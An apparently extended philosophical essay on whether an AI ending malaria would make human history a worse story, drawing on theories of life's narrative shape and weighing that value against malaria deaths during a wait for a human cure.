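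Simon Keller's example of two would-be novelists, which Kauppinen discusses, is a better guide to AI than Velleman's lottery. Bill publishes his novel. Steve never finishes his, but he wins the lottery and ends up with the same self-esteem and enjoyment as Bill. If both men wanted to write a novel, Steve has failed. If they really wanted fame and self-esteem, both have succeeded, and they differ only in how much they deserve their success. An AI cure for malaria is like the version in which both succeed, because people who fight malaria want the disease to end, and the cure ends it.

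In an invented example, the event that ends malaria contributes 10 to the doctor's goal, and the goal has a value of 10. If she helped to run the campaign that succeeded, her desert might be 0.8, and the formula makes the event worth 10 × 10 × 0.8 = 80. If the undirected system ended malaria with hardly any help from her, her desert might be 0.1, and the event is worth 10 × 10 × 0.1 = 10.

The rescue is worth much less than the victory, as the objection requires, but it is still worth something. If malaria would otherwise have continued, the rescue improves the doctor's story as well as her health. It is worse than the alternative only if people would otherwise have ended malaria themselves. The agency account therefore supports step 5 only on that condition, and nobody can be sure it holds.

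Kauppinen also thinks that rain that saves two farmers' crops means more to the one who worked harder. By the same reasoning, an AI cure would be worth more to the doctor than to someone who had never thought about malaria. This complicates the idea that a rescue is worst for those who have struggled longest. The doctor loses more than a bystander if the AI succeeds first, because she might have succeeded herself, but she also gains more from the cure.

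A rescue also doesn't undo what the doctor has already done. Kauppinen imagines a man called Martin Luther Bling, whose life matches Martin Luther King's until 1966. After that, Bling sells his name to advertisers and opens a civil rights theme park with segregated facilities, which damages the cause he had served. Later events have to do this kind of damage to spoil earlier work. The patients the doctor cured in her third year stay cured no matter how malaria ends.

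In case (b), researchers use AI to design a vaccine. Kauppinen bases desert on the use of a person's abilities because, he says, mere effort is often stupid. The researchers are therefore no less deserving just because AI saves them work, as long as they still need skill and judgement to choose the target and test the designs.

### Dorsey's lost weekend

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, argues that the shape account is mistaken. He compares O. J. Simpson, who went from fame as a footballer to a murder trial and later prison, with an invented opposite, J. O. Nospmis, who goes to prison for armed robbery as a young woman and later becomes a much-loved basketball coach. Dorsey agrees that her life has something good that Simpson's lacks, but he thinks this good is the success of her long-term projects and that the rising shape of her life is only a sign of it.

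To show this, Dorsey uses cases in which the shape changes but the projects do not. Someone enjoys a football party on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and has only partly recovered by Sunday. On another weekend he starts out ill, improves, and ends with an equally good party on Sunday. The second weekend gets better as it goes on, but it hardly seems better overall. Dorsey then imagines two people who spend their whole lives on machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine slowly increases the dose from a low start, and the other does the reverse. The order does not seem to matter here either. Finally, he compares the careers of Jack McKeon, who won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies, and the American footballer John Riggins, who reached his peak at 33. Each had the success that suits his career, and McKeon's life is not better just because his success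 came later.

The weekend and pleasure machine examples are convincing, and they help the objection. They count against the shape account, on which a rescue is as good as a victory, and in favor of Dorsey's view that it matters whose project succeeded.

He also doubts that the value of these connections needs a separate term. Suppose someone wanders into the ceremony for the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best player in American college football, and happens to win it. Dorsey thinks winning would be good for this person, but less good than for a player who had worked for years. The player's work can therefore raise the score of the moment when he wins. The table scores one life both ways, using invented numbers.

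| Method | Ten bad years | Ten good years | Separate term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velleman | −50 | +50 | +10 | +10 |
| Dorsey | −50 | +60 | none | +10 |

Dorsey points out that the two methods can rank lives in the same order, so the objection does not need Velleman's claim that a life is more than a sum.

However, Velleman has a reason to keep the term separate. He thinks some turns of plot may be so bad that no number of good moments could make up for them. If an outside rescue were one of these, step 6 would be much easier to defend, but nothing in his examples suggests that it is. He also holds that what is good for someone at a particular moment matters in its own right, and that the value of her life as a whole does not automatically override it. The doctor's ten good years would still be good for her even if she found the ending disappointing.

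### Whether later events can waste earlier effort

In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) defend the older view that a life's value is the sum of its moments and that later events never change the value of earlier ones. They account for connections between moments by splitting a person's welfare at each moment into three parts: how good the moment is on its own, how much her past adds to or takes away from it, and what she expects, or could expect, of her future. When an actor wins an Academy Award after decades of obscurity, the award is worth more to him because of those decades, but it doesn't change how good or bad they were.

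Hersch and Weltman use this approach to criticise Kauppinen. By his formula, an athlete's painful training adds to the value of her life if she goes on to win and takes away from it if she loses. Hersch and Weltman think this makes the worth of her effort depend on luck. In their view, the training was worthwhile at the time if it could reasonably be expected to help. They compare her case to that of a banker whose good investments failed through bad luck, and whom it would be unreasonable to fire.

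If they are right, a cure from an AI cannot make the doctor's first ten years a waste, because the value of her trials depended only on their reasonable chance of helping. The cure could still make the day it arrives less valuable to her, because she could not look back on work of hers that had led to it. So even philosophers who think the value of a life is the sum of the value of its parts can accept a version of the agency account, if it is limited to people who are alive when the disease ends.

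Hersch and Weltman's point about luck is a good one about how much credit someone deserves, but it is less convincing about what people want for themselves. A scientist who discovers that her life's work rested on a contaminated sample probably won't find much comfort in the thought that she couldn't have known, because she wanted her work to help, not just to have a good chance of helping. Hersch and Weltman accept that their theory can't account for all of this feeling, and they think some of the feeling comes from caring about the project for its own sake.

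### People who do not live their lives as stories

In "Against Narrativity" (2004), the philosopher Galen Strawson denied both that everyone thinks of their life as a narrative and that everyone should. He doesn't think of his own life that way. If many people are like him, it would be risky to base premise 4 on a universal wish for a satisfying plot.

Kauppinen accepts that such people can live good lives, because his formula measures real connections between what people do and what happens, not the stories they tell. A doctor who never thinks of her life as a story can still have helped to end a disease. This seems right, but it also means that plot matters to him only as a way of describing how actions lead to results.

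A commenter on Connie Rosati's *Narrative and Personal Good* raised Strawson's worry that thinking of one's life as a story may be harmful. He added that people whose lives are going badly should try to improve them instead of comforting themselves with a false story. The same concern applies to seeing the long fight against malaria as a noble struggle that deserves a fitting end.

### How much achievement can explain

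Rosati agrees that the value of a life depends partly on how its parts fit together, but she doubts that calling this "narrative" adds anything. When a pianist succeeds, it is simpler to say that she achieved something worthwhile and that it took years than to say that her success changed the meaning of her early years of study. Rosati's essay is about how stories might benefit the people who tell them, and she thinks they do so mainly through their effects. For example, a truthful but encouraging account of their own life may help someone keep going after a failure.

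Achievement, in the sense of competently bringing about a difficult result, explains most of the cases. The politician achieves something by winning the election but not by winning the lottery, and the couple who stay together achieve a happy marriage. But Kauppinen points out that theories based on achievement can't account for effort that ends up helping with a different goal, as when the lessons of a failed marriage help a later one. The two marriages aren't a single long achievement, because people in a first marriage aren't trying to succeed at a second. Illness fits even less well, because Velleman thinks people have a special reason to learn from a grave illness, even though falling ill is not an attempt to achieve anything.

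The cases that achievement cannot explain all involve redemption, and they give the objection little support because people can make something of their misfortunes after a rescue as well as after a victory. A rescue is worse because they did not bring about the result themselves, and achievement explains that without appeal to plots. Premise 4 then amounts to the claim that when a machine ends malaria, some people miss an achievement they might otherwise have had. This is plausible, but the loss is much smaller than the spoiling of human history.

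### From one life to many

The doctor lives through both the hardship and its end, whereas most of malaria's victims died before any end was in sight. The ten bad years and ten good years in the numerical example could instead be split between two children. One has the bad years and dies at ten. The other is born after the disease has gone, has the good years, and dies at ten of something else. The sum is still zero, but neither child's life goes from bad to good. If the good decade came first, there would still be one good life and one bad one. If a history that improves is better than one that declines, it is not better for either child.

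Velleman's theory does little to support the objection. He argues that a sequence of events can be good for someone only if she can care about the sequence. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, and concludes that its good moments never add up to a good life. Humanity has no single mind that could care about its history. Individual people do care about it, so a defender of the objection has to show how a group's history can affect the value of its members' lives.

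In a footnote, Kauppinen responds to a question from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman about two gay men. One lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and the other lives through the reverse. Neither does anything to cause the change, but the first man's life still seems better. Kauppinen speculates that when people identify with a group, their own story becomes part of the group's story and gains or loses value with it. If so, someone who sees the fight against malaria as her own too might share in a victory she did nothing to win, and might lose that share if a machine won instead. The idea is plausible for health workers and for families who have lived with the disease, but fewer people identify that strongly with humanity as a whole.

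Velleman thinks the way a hardship ends could matter even to someone who has died, because the story of her life may continue after her death. Kauppinen thinks that when a person's goal succeeds after her death, her life was better during the years she worked for it, because she turns out not to have been wasting her time. Hersch and Weltman discuss an example from Dorsey's later work, in which a physicist called Albert dies a year before he can finish his life's research. His student Joan completes it for his sake, using tools he had built. Dorsey thinks this makes Albert's life better. Hersch and Weltman reply that Albert already had the benefit while he was alive, because with students like Joan he could expect someone to finish the work.

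Suppose an AI finishes the work instead. If it uses Albert's tools, his research contributes as much as it did when Joan used them. He loses only the fact that someone finished the work for his sake. So if the dead can benefit at all, an AI's cure that builds on earlier malaria research does dead researchers nearly as much good as a cure found by humans would, and much more than no cure.

Most people who have died of malaria were not researchers. A two-year-old who died of it in 1900 had made no plans or efforts against the disease that a later success could redeem. To include her, the objection needs a kind of value that belongs to the history itself and not to anyone in it. One possible model, which Velleman mentions, is the belief that a fair distribution of benefits is good over and above the benefits people receive. Perhaps a history in which people overcome their own hardships is good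 in a similar way. But an unfair distribution usually leaves someone with less than her share, and it is hard to name anyone who would be left with less if outside help ended malaria, apart from the people who were about to end it themselves.

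## Whether standards for stories apply to real events

If outside help ended malaria and left nobody worse off, a defender of the objection could still say that history had become worse, just as a bad ending makes a play worse even if nobody in the audience minds. This argument relies on premise 4, the transfer, without any support from theories about what makes a life go well. The usual reply is that it applies the rules of literary criticism to ethics. Those rules exist because of what plays and novels are, and an epidemic is a different kind of thing.

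### Lamarque's five principles

The philosopher Peter Lamarque argued for keeping the two apart in *On the Distance between Literary Narratives and Real-Life Narratives* (2007). He begins by agreeing that fictional people matter to real ones. Many readers treat Jane Eyre or Oliver Twist almost as friends and compare their own troubles with theirs. What he rejects is the idea that lives are themselves like novels. His reason is that readers of literature follow principles that do not fit real people and events. Morales Maciel and Moreira (2023), in *Narraciones de vida y narraciones literarias*, list five:

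1. Identity: a character is whatever the descriptions in the text make her.
2. Opacity: readers attend to how the text presents something, as well as to what it presents.
3. Function: readers can ask of any detail what it does for the work.
4. Teleology: what an event contributes to the finished work can explain why it happens.
5. Theme: readers look for general subjects that connect the details.

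A novelist has complete power over the identities of characters. *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves* describes a hypothetical novel about a woman called Eve. Halfway through, it turns out that the name has referred to two different women. The novelist can decide this, but a biographer who treated two women as one would have made a mistake.

Stories are opaque, meaning that their wording is part of their content. Replacing "London" in a Sherlock Holmes story with "the city where Boris Johnson lives" would wreck the story. The same change might make a news report clumsy, but the report would still be true. The end of malaria is like the subject of a news report, because it would save the same children whether people described it as a triumph or an anticlimax.

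Morales Maciel and Moreira illustrate function and theme with Franz Kafka's *The Castle*. Olga lends her sister Amalia a garnet necklace for a village party. The necklace seems decorative until an official from the castle sends a contemptuous letter to the girl with the garnet necklace. It then symbolizes how the castle treats the village's women, and it makes sense to ask why Kafka put it there.

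Teleology, the explanation of events by the purpose they serve, matters most for the objection. In Thomas Hardy's *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*, a collision with a mail cart kills the family's horse. It happens because Tess fell asleep at the reins and her lantern went out, but also because Hardy needed the family to be desperate enough to send her to some rich relations. If a real horse died this way, the sleeping driver and the lantern would be the whole explanation. Even if the accident led the driver to meet a rich cousin, it would not have happened for that purpose.

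Complaints about a deus ex machina depend on explaining an event by what the author needed. In *Medea*, the chariot arrives because Euripides had to get Medea out of Corinth, and the audience can tell. An AI that ended malaria would exist because of things like funding and computer chips, not because an author needed it to rescue a plot.

Lamarque also holds that people know how to value a narrative only when they know what kind of narrative it is. A quick recovery can ruin a novel about an illness, but it doesn't make a patient's medical notes about the same illness any worse.

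### Stories before anyone tells them

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that lives have the form of a narrative before anyone tells them. An action makes sense only to someone who knows what led up to it and what it is for. A woman carrying a cool box up a hill in Mali is delivering vaccines for a campaign, but an observer who doesn't know about the campaign sees only a woman with a box. On MacIntyre's view, the story is already part of what she is doing. Vice (2003), in *Literature and the Narrative Self*, quotes his claim that real characters differ from imaginary ones only in "the degree of their authorship of that form and of their own deeds".

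Lamarque has denied that ordinary people narrate their lives. *Identity Problems for Narrative Selves* also criticizes the narrative view, but it treats this denial as irrelevant because neither MacIntyre nor those who side with him need the narration to be explicit.

MacIntyre's view makes premise 2 more plausible, because a campaign against malaria has a beginning, an aim and obstacles whether or not anyone writes about it. It gives much less support to premise 4, because medical notes, court judgments and football reports also have narrative form, and nobody expects them to meet the standards of good drama. MacIntyre does have a standard for lives. Hutto notes in *Narrative and Understanding Persons* that MacIntyre and others compare a person's moral development to a medieval quest, whose goal is unclear at the start. But the knights in those stories often accept help from hermits and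 visions, and readers don't think less of the quest because of it.

Muñoz-Corcuera (2016) argues that critics of the comparison between people and characters rely on a formal notion of narrative that narrative theorists do not share. He thinks the theorists mean something closer to a way of understanding. If he is right, Lamarque's principles may not undermine MacIntyre's view, but they still count against the deus ex machina objection, because it does compare history with works of art.

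The literary scholar Hanna Meretoja thinks it is a mistake to ask whether stories in fiction and in life are the same or different. They are alike in some important ways and unlike in others, and she thinks both sides of the debate tend to share bad assumptions about facts and raw experience. She sees every narrative as an interpretation that depends on a culture and changes over time. Literature can also give a culture ways of thinking, acting and feeling that it would otherwise lack.

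Meretoja's view helps explain how a bad plot could do real harm. People who grew up with stories about heroic doctors might see a cure from an undirected machine as a humiliation, which would affect how they lived with it. But if interpretations depend on culture, there is no single standard that the cure has failed to meet. One audience may find an ending contrived while another, such as Tolkien's readers, sees it as grace.

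People also interpret only part of their lives through stories. *Literature—Narrative—Forms of Life* proposes that a life includes both narrative interpretation and a wide range of other experiences. For example, a child with malaria wants her fever to stop long before she has any view about how that should happen.

### A fault without an author

Calling an ending contrived implies that somebody contrived it. A critic who dislikes the chariot in which Medea escapes is criticising a choice by Euripides, who could have given her a ship. History has no author who could have chosen better, so it cannot have a contrived ending, however strange its events are.

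Real events often unfold in ways that would seem contrived in a story. By the end of 1761, Frederick the Great of Prussia was close to losing the Seven Years' War. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth, one of his most determined enemies, died. Her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick and made peace within months, and Prussia survived. Critics would call this bad plotting in a play, but historians, who argue about how much it mattered, do not consider it a flaw in the war.

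People who believe God directs history do think it has an author. But Tolkien was one of them, and he praised that author for a sudden rescue.

The argument does not fully answer the objection, though. A landscape can be ugly even if nobody painted it, and perhaps the same is true of a history. Instead of calling the rescue contrived, a defender of the objection could say only that nothing people did prepared for it. That would be a fact about the events whether or not anyone wrote them.

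The defender then has to explain why it is bad for a real event to be unprepared. In a tragedy, an unprepared ending spoils the audience's pleasure of seeing how one event leads to another. People living through an epidemic are not watching it for pleasure. Future historians are a kind of audience, but it would be odd to want malaria to end differently so that they had something more satisfying to write about.

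### The builders as authors

A defender of the objection might answer that some real endings have authors. People who build an AI to end malaria choose how the story ends, much as Euripides chose Medea's chariot, so a critic can blame them for the ending. Some things in real life can also be explained by their function, since the builders could truthfully say that a mosquito carries a certain gene in order to end the disease. Lamarque's contrast between literature and life needs to allow for things that people design.

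But engineers, unlike playwrights, live in the history they are changing, and their decisions are among its events. Euripides is not a character in *Medea*, so his decision to send a chariot does nothing to prepare for it within the plot. Premise 3 therefore becomes weaker as the builders become more like authors. In case (b), the researchers choose the ending, so it follows from people's decisions and is hardly an outside rescue. In case (c), nobody chose to end malaria, so the rescue comes from outside but has no author to blame.

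The hardest case for this reply is an intermediate one, in which a company deliberately builds an undirected system because it wants hardships to end without human involvement. The company has then chosen how they end. It might well deserve criticism, most obviously for deciding for billions of people without asking them. That criticism is about power, and it would be equally valid if the company's plan made a good story.

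Authors and builders also have different reasons for choosing an ending. A playwright chooses one for its effect on an audience, and no real person dies when he adds a murder. Suppose the researchers in (b) had a vaccine ready in March but held it back until other scientists could finish one without AI, because that would make a better story. They would be acting like authors, and any parent whose child died during the delay would have a grievance against them.

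### What stories need and lives do not

If standards for stories applied to life in general, they would recommend a great deal of misery. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card, who says that "stories are about people's pain", and the writing teacher Jack Bickham, who says that "every scene must end in disaster". Yudkowsky recalls that he could not write fiction as a child because he kept letting things go well for his characters. He then considers an argument:

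1. A world without pain or sorrow contains no stories worth reading.
2. A world that nobody would want to read about is a world where nobody would want to live.
3. So every good life needs a little pain.

He doubts the comparison works, because "the best story and the best life will be produced by different criteria". He asks readers when assassins last shot at them, and whether their lives seem emptier without it.

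The same test applies to the malaria campaign in case (a). By Bickham's rule, the campaign would be better if the first vaccine failed, a militia burned the clinics, and the doctor's daughter fell ill just before the team reached the last village. Aristotle preferred tragic heroes who fall into misfortune, so his standard would favour something worse. Nobody wants any of this to happen, so premise 4 cannot be true of every standard for stories.

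A defender of the objection could accept this result, since the objection claims only that a bad plot makes events worse in one respect. A militia attack would then improve history in that respect and make it much worse in others. This position is consistent, but few people would agree that the attack would improve history in any respect.

Yudkowsky also suggests why stories might need pain when lives do not. Words on a page are a weak stimulus, so writers have to exaggerate to make readers feel something. Pain is easier to produce than pleasure, and people mind losing something about two to two and a half times as much as they enjoy gaining it, so a writer who wants a strong reaction will use suffering. If this is right, great novels contain suffering partly because readers are hard to move, which is no guide to how anyone should live.

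### A future with no story worth reading

Yudkowsky does not dismiss stories entirely. He once imagined AI as a safe genie that grants individual wishes, and noticed that such a world would have no stories, because people would wish their problems away. He later decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and that the lack of stories "could have been a productive indicator". In 2026, Altman described much the same kind of AI as something to look forward to.

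The difficulty of imagining a story set in some future is a reason for concern only because of what it may indicate. It could mean that nothing people do there makes any difference, which would be bad, or it could mean that contentment is hard to write about. If someone checks and finds that the second explanation is correct, the difficulty gives no further reason to reject that future. Italy has been free of malaria since 1970, and its novelists still find things to write about, so ending the disease does not even create this difficulty.

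*Serious Stories* also describes readers' irritation when the villain gives up before the final battle, apologises and befriends the hero. Yudkowsky asks whether that feeling would "transfer over from the story to real life", which is nearly the same question as premise 4. He does not settle it, but he suggests that stories may need striving instead of pain, and that if the feeling is a pointless quirk, people might one day remove it from their brains. The end of the Cold War is some evidence that the feeling does not transfer, since hardly anyone felt cheated when it ended without a final battle between the superpowers.

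In his essay "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun", which Yudkowsky quotes, George Orwell tried to explain why imaginary utopias repel readers. He thought people could not describe happiness, or perhaps even imagine it, "except in terms of contrast". In his view, Dickens could make a poor family seem happy over a roast goose, but the inhabitants of perfect worlds had no spontaneous gaiety and were usually rather repulsive.

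Orwell's point may be only about describing happiness, which would make it a problem for novelists. If it is also true of happiness itself, people who remember malaria will enjoy its absence more than their grandchildren will. But that would be equally true after the human campaign in (a) and the machine's cure in (c), because relief depends on the disease being gone, so contrast gives no reason to prefer a human victory. Yudkowsky also doubts that happiness needs pain for comparison. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that they find a shortage of pleasure unbearable.

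He tentatively prefers a future that still has broken legs and broken hearts but no "broken people". He wants people there to have enough sorrow to understand today's stories, though he admits he may just be afraid of a bigger change. He lists starvation and AIDS among the meaningless sorrows to get rid of, and malaria plainly belongs with them.

### Choosing which standards to keep

A defender of the objection can respond by applying fewer of the standards for stories to real events. On this view, someone can think that people's actions should matter to how things turn out without wanting militias and relapses. The table compares this standard with some others.

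| Standard for stories | Do people want it in life? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Things should get worse before they get better | no | somebody has to suffer |
| Every detail should serve a purpose | no | most details of a good day serve none |
| Luck should not solve the hero's problem | no | good luck is welcome |
| The ending should surprise | rarely | people like to be able to plan |
| What people do should affect the outcome | usually | people want some control over their lives |

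The defender needs a principle for keeping the last standard and dropping the others. Otherwise, she is only picking the standard that supports the conclusion she already wanted.

If she kept every standard that hurts nobody, she would keep too many. A life in which every detail served a purpose need not hurt anyone, but no life is worse because an umbrella bought in childhood never turned out to be important. If she instead kept the standards that people still care about on reflection, she might get the right list, but she would not have explained why people care about those standards and not the rest.

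The value of agency explains why the standard would apply to real events. It is good for people to shape what happens to them by their own choices and efforts, and this would be true even if nobody had ever told a story. Readers may enjoy plots in which characters' choices count partly because they already care about this in their own lives. If so, the standard came from life, and defenders of the objection can appeal to it without mentioning plots.

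Two imagined cases can show whether people care about agency or plot. In the first, the undirected system hints at its plans for ten years before it ends malaria, so everyone can see how the ending grew out of earlier events, as Aristotle thought endings should. The plot is excellent, but human effort has made no difference. In the second, people end malaria through 40 years of committee meetings, small grants and better window screens, with no turning point, and nobody notices the last case. The first case has the better plot, so a person who regrets it and takes pride in the second cares about agency.

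The end of smallpox was also untidy. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in 1977. He recovered, later helped the campaign against polio, and died of malaria in 2013. In 1978, smallpox killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, who probably caught it from a laboratory in the building where she worked. The eradication of smallpox is no less impressive, even though a novelist would hesitate to use these events.

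Agency may not explain all the value of the fight against malaria. Some of it may lie in later people finishing what earlier people began, and the system's ten years of careful hints would not replace that either.

If the objection is based on the value of agency, that value also counts in favour of a malaria cure from an undirected machine, because malaria takes agency away. A child who dies of it at two never gets to choose how to live, and a farmer with a fever cannot plant her field.

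### Trying to be a good character

The word "self-authorship" still partly relies on the literary comparison, and Vice gives reasons to be careful with it. She takes the claim that people are characters in stories literally and asks what would happen to someone who tried to live by it. She understands its appeal, since people would like to look back at the end of their lives and see progress rather than just one thing after another.

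Vice's main example is Isabel Archer, the heroine of Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, who tries to mould herself to an ideal of freedom and nobility. Vice draws on an essay by Paul Seabright, who thinks Isabel is driven by a fear that her life will make a banal story. Her efforts damage her character and her happiness. A civilisation that regretted a cure because it had come too easily would have a fear similar to Isabel's.

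People who try to turn their lives into art can also harm others. One of Vice's examples is Gilbert Osmond, whom Isabel marries. Vice writes that such people "forget that others are not objects in their private collections". Someone who thinks humanity deserves a noble last act against malaria risks seeing patients this way, as people whose illness gives the heroes something to overcome. Vice is grateful that a few people, such as Gandhi and Mandela, have lived on a heroic scale, but she thinks such roles can distance them from the people around them and make everyone else forget that these heroes are human.

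Vice also points out that a life in the best novels need not be neat. She follows the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that great fiction needs form but leaves room for accident, because "human life is chancy and incomplete". A reader who learned from such novels would not expect the hardships of history to end in a well-constructed way.

Vice distinguishes autonomy from authorship. An author can go back and change the opening chapters, but an autonomous person starts from circumstances she did not choose, tries to see them clearly, and decides how to respond. Malaria is one of those circumstances for millions of people. If a machine ended it, they could not change how it ended, but they would still have to decide what to do with the years they gained.

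## Weighing a better story against the welfare of those who suffer

Suppose step 5 of the objection is true, and history would be somewhat worse if a machine ended malaria than if people did. Step 6, that humanity should refuse or delay the rescue, follows only if the better history is worth more than what people would lose while waiting for it. Malaria kills at a fairly steady rate, so it is possible to estimate that loss.

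### What a wait would cost

The World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) gives its latest estimate of malaria deaths, 610,000 in 2024. About 95% of those deaths were in the WHO African Region, and WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025) adds that three-quarters of the people who died there were under five.

Suppose the undirected system in case (c) could end malaria at once, while a human campaign would take another ten or twenty years. If the toll stayed at 610,000 a year, a ten-year wait would cost 6.1 million lives and a twenty-year wait 12.2 million. But a campaign that is going to succeed should save more people each year as it goes on. If deaths fall by a fraction *r* every year, the total over *n* years is

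610,000 × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] ÷ *r*

| Yearly fall in deaths | Ten-year wait | Twenty-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 million | 12.2 million |
| 3% | 5.3 million | 9.3 million |
| 10% | 4.0 million | 5.4 million |

A fall of 3% a year matches the long-run trend in the death rate, which WHO estimates fell from 28.6 per 100,000 people at risk in 2000 to 13.8 in 2024. Nearly all of that fall came before 2015. Since then the population at risk has grown faster than the death rate has fallen, so annual deaths have risen from 578,000 to 610,000. The 10% row therefore assumes faster progress than the human campaign has achieved.

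Single countries sometimes do much better. AllAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that recorded malaria deaths there fell by 44% in one year, from around 3,500 to just under 2,000. If malaria deaths fell that fast worldwide every year, about 1.4 million people would still die during a ten-year wait, most of them in the first three years.

All these totals assume that the human cure arrives on time. Malaria control has prevented about 14 million deaths since 2000, and WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports that 25 countries are introducing vaccines. But the parasite is becoming resistant to the main drugs, and in 2024 governments and donors provided only $3.9 billion of the $9.3 billion a year that WHO wanted by 2025. On the current path, WHO expects a death rate of 13.2 per 100,000 in 2030, against a target of 1.5. Turning down the machine's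 cure would therefore mean giving up a certain cure for a human one that might not come.

At the 2024 rate, malaria kills about 1,700 people a day, so if the system in (c) waited a month for governments to approve its plan, about 51,000 people would die. The delay may still be justified, because nobody can recall the mosquitoes after their release, and the people who live among them have a right to a say. But these reasons are about safety and consent, and they would be just as strong if nobody cared how the story went.

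### What the better ending would have to be worth

Most of the dead are small children, so suppose each death takes away an average of 50 years of life. If the toll stays constant, a ten-year wait means 6.1 million deaths and 6.1 million × 50 = 305 million lost years of life. The wait is worthwhile only if a human victory is worth at least that much to somebody.

If all eight billion people alive shared the benefit equally, the human victory would have to be worth about 14 days of life to each of them, or 28 days for a twenty-year wait. Hardly anyone would give up two weeks of healthy life so that humans, rather than AI, ended malaria. In 2024, funding for malaria programmes fell about $5.4 billion short of WHO's target, or roughly 70 cents for each person in the world, and nobody made up the difference. This is weak evidence against a strong desire for a human victory, since people often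 fail to pay for things they value if they hope others will.

Perhaps the value goes mainly to the people who would end malaria, since on the agency account success is worth more to those who brought it about. Suppose a million researchers and health workers would each have a better life because they had helped to end malaria themselves. Each of those improvements would have to be worth 305 years of life, or about six whole lives, which is more than any career is worth.

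### Welfare first, trade-offs and basic needs

Calculations like these assume that enough narrative value could in principle make up for lost lives. Someone who thinks that welfare always comes first rejects this. On that view, narrative value can break a tie between outcomes that are equally good for people, but it can never outweigh any loss of welfare. This position is attractive because it never allows treatment for the sick, or a child's vaccine, to be withheld for the sake of the dignity of the human story.

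Welfare-first reasoning has a problem: it protects trivial interests as completely as serious ones. Suppose a team is one day away from finishing a cure for hiccups after 30 years of work, and a machine could release the same cure today. Welfare-first reasoning favours the machine because it would spare a few people a day of hiccups, but most people would let the team finish. Governments also pay for archaeology and opera while some of their citizens are ill, and few people think all such spending is wrong.

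Allowing trade-offs explains the museum and hiccup cure cases. It also fits how people weigh lives against other values elsewhere. When a city keeps its medieval streets, ambulances sometimes arrive later, and most residents accept this. A defender could argue that a better history must likewise be worth some delay, and that the only dispute is about how much.

But small benefits to enough people can then add up to a reason for letting someone die. Two weeks of life is a lot to ask of everyone alive. If another 100 billion people live after malaria has gone and each gets some value from the human victory, the required share falls to about one day, and with a trillion people it falls to less than three hours. Enough future people could therefore justify almost any wait, if each of them valued the story even slightly. A defender who accepts that reasoning for malaria would also have to accept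 it for smallpox, and wish that the campaign had turned down any help that made its victory less impressive.

A third position is that narrative value counts only once people have met their basic needs. Bostrom comes close to this in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he suggests that considerations "rightly dismissed as frivolous" today may become important once more urgent problems are solved. This fits how people behave in emergencies. A mother whose child has a high fever does not ask who invented the medicine, though she might be interested a year later.

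Applied strictly, though, the rule insults poor people, who care about more than their basic needs. A village without clean water may insist on digging its own well instead of waiting for a charity, and its adults would be right to resent an outsider who told them their pride could wait. The rule also ruins the objection. Disease, poverty and war are failures to meet basic needs, so narrative value would start to count only after the hardships in premise 2 were over.

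The rule is no longer insulting if it covers only other people's needs. The villagers may then put up with thirst to do the work themselves, but nobody else may leave them thirsty to improve the story. This version seems better than either of the other positions. It allows the hiccup team its extra day, since nobody's basic needs are at stake, and it does not let the mild interest of a trillion descendants outweigh the needs of a dying child. It rules out step 6 for malaria, because most of the people who would die during the wait are too young to choose it.

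### Jones in the transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives an example that shows why adding up small benefits can go wrong (quoted in Bertram 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if they wait.

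Scanlon thinks they should free Jones now, however many people are watching. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain only of missing fifteen minutes of football. The theory considers each person's complaint separately, so the viewers cannot combine theirs to outweigh his.

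Waiting for a human cure is even harder to justify by this test. A child with malaria has the strongest complaint anyone could have. The strongest complaint on the other side probably belongs to someone like the doctor in Mali, who has spent ten years hoping to help end the disease, since everyone else would lose only a slightly better history. The doctor's disappointment is real, but it is much less serious than the death of one of her patients.

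Jones will at least be alive when the match ends, but a two-year-old who dies in the third year of a ten-year wait gets nothing from the victory in the tenth. Only the survivors enjoy it, and the machine would have saved them too. It is hard to see how the people who chose to wait could justify her death to her parents. They could not claim that she would have agreed, because she was too young to have a view about the history of medicine. An adult who cares enough about a human victory may refuse the vaccine for herself, but that does not entitle her to refuse it for others. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky similarly refuses to assume that people in the future would want their world to have involved "another chunk of pain".

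Scanlon's theory does not allow a defender of the objection to answer that the better history is valuable in itself, whoever enjoys it. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that when the question is what people owe to each other, the theory rules out direct appeals to impersonal values, such as natural beauty or cultural goods, and allows only considerations that bear on particular individuals. A well-shaped history might be a fine thing, but that gives nobody a complaint to weigh against the child's.

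Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, thought the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions, though he joked that some members of the Harvard philosophy department might switch off the transmitter. He may be right that many football fans would hesitate. But the child's situation is like one in which Jones is going to die before the final whistle, and fans would probably hesitate much less in that case.

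The case also does not depend on accepting Scanlon's whole theory. A commenter on *Moral categories and consequentialism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that the transmitter room is not an objection to consequentialism itself, the view that only outcomes matter morally. A consequentialist can think that an hour of agony is a worse outcome than any number of interrupted matches.

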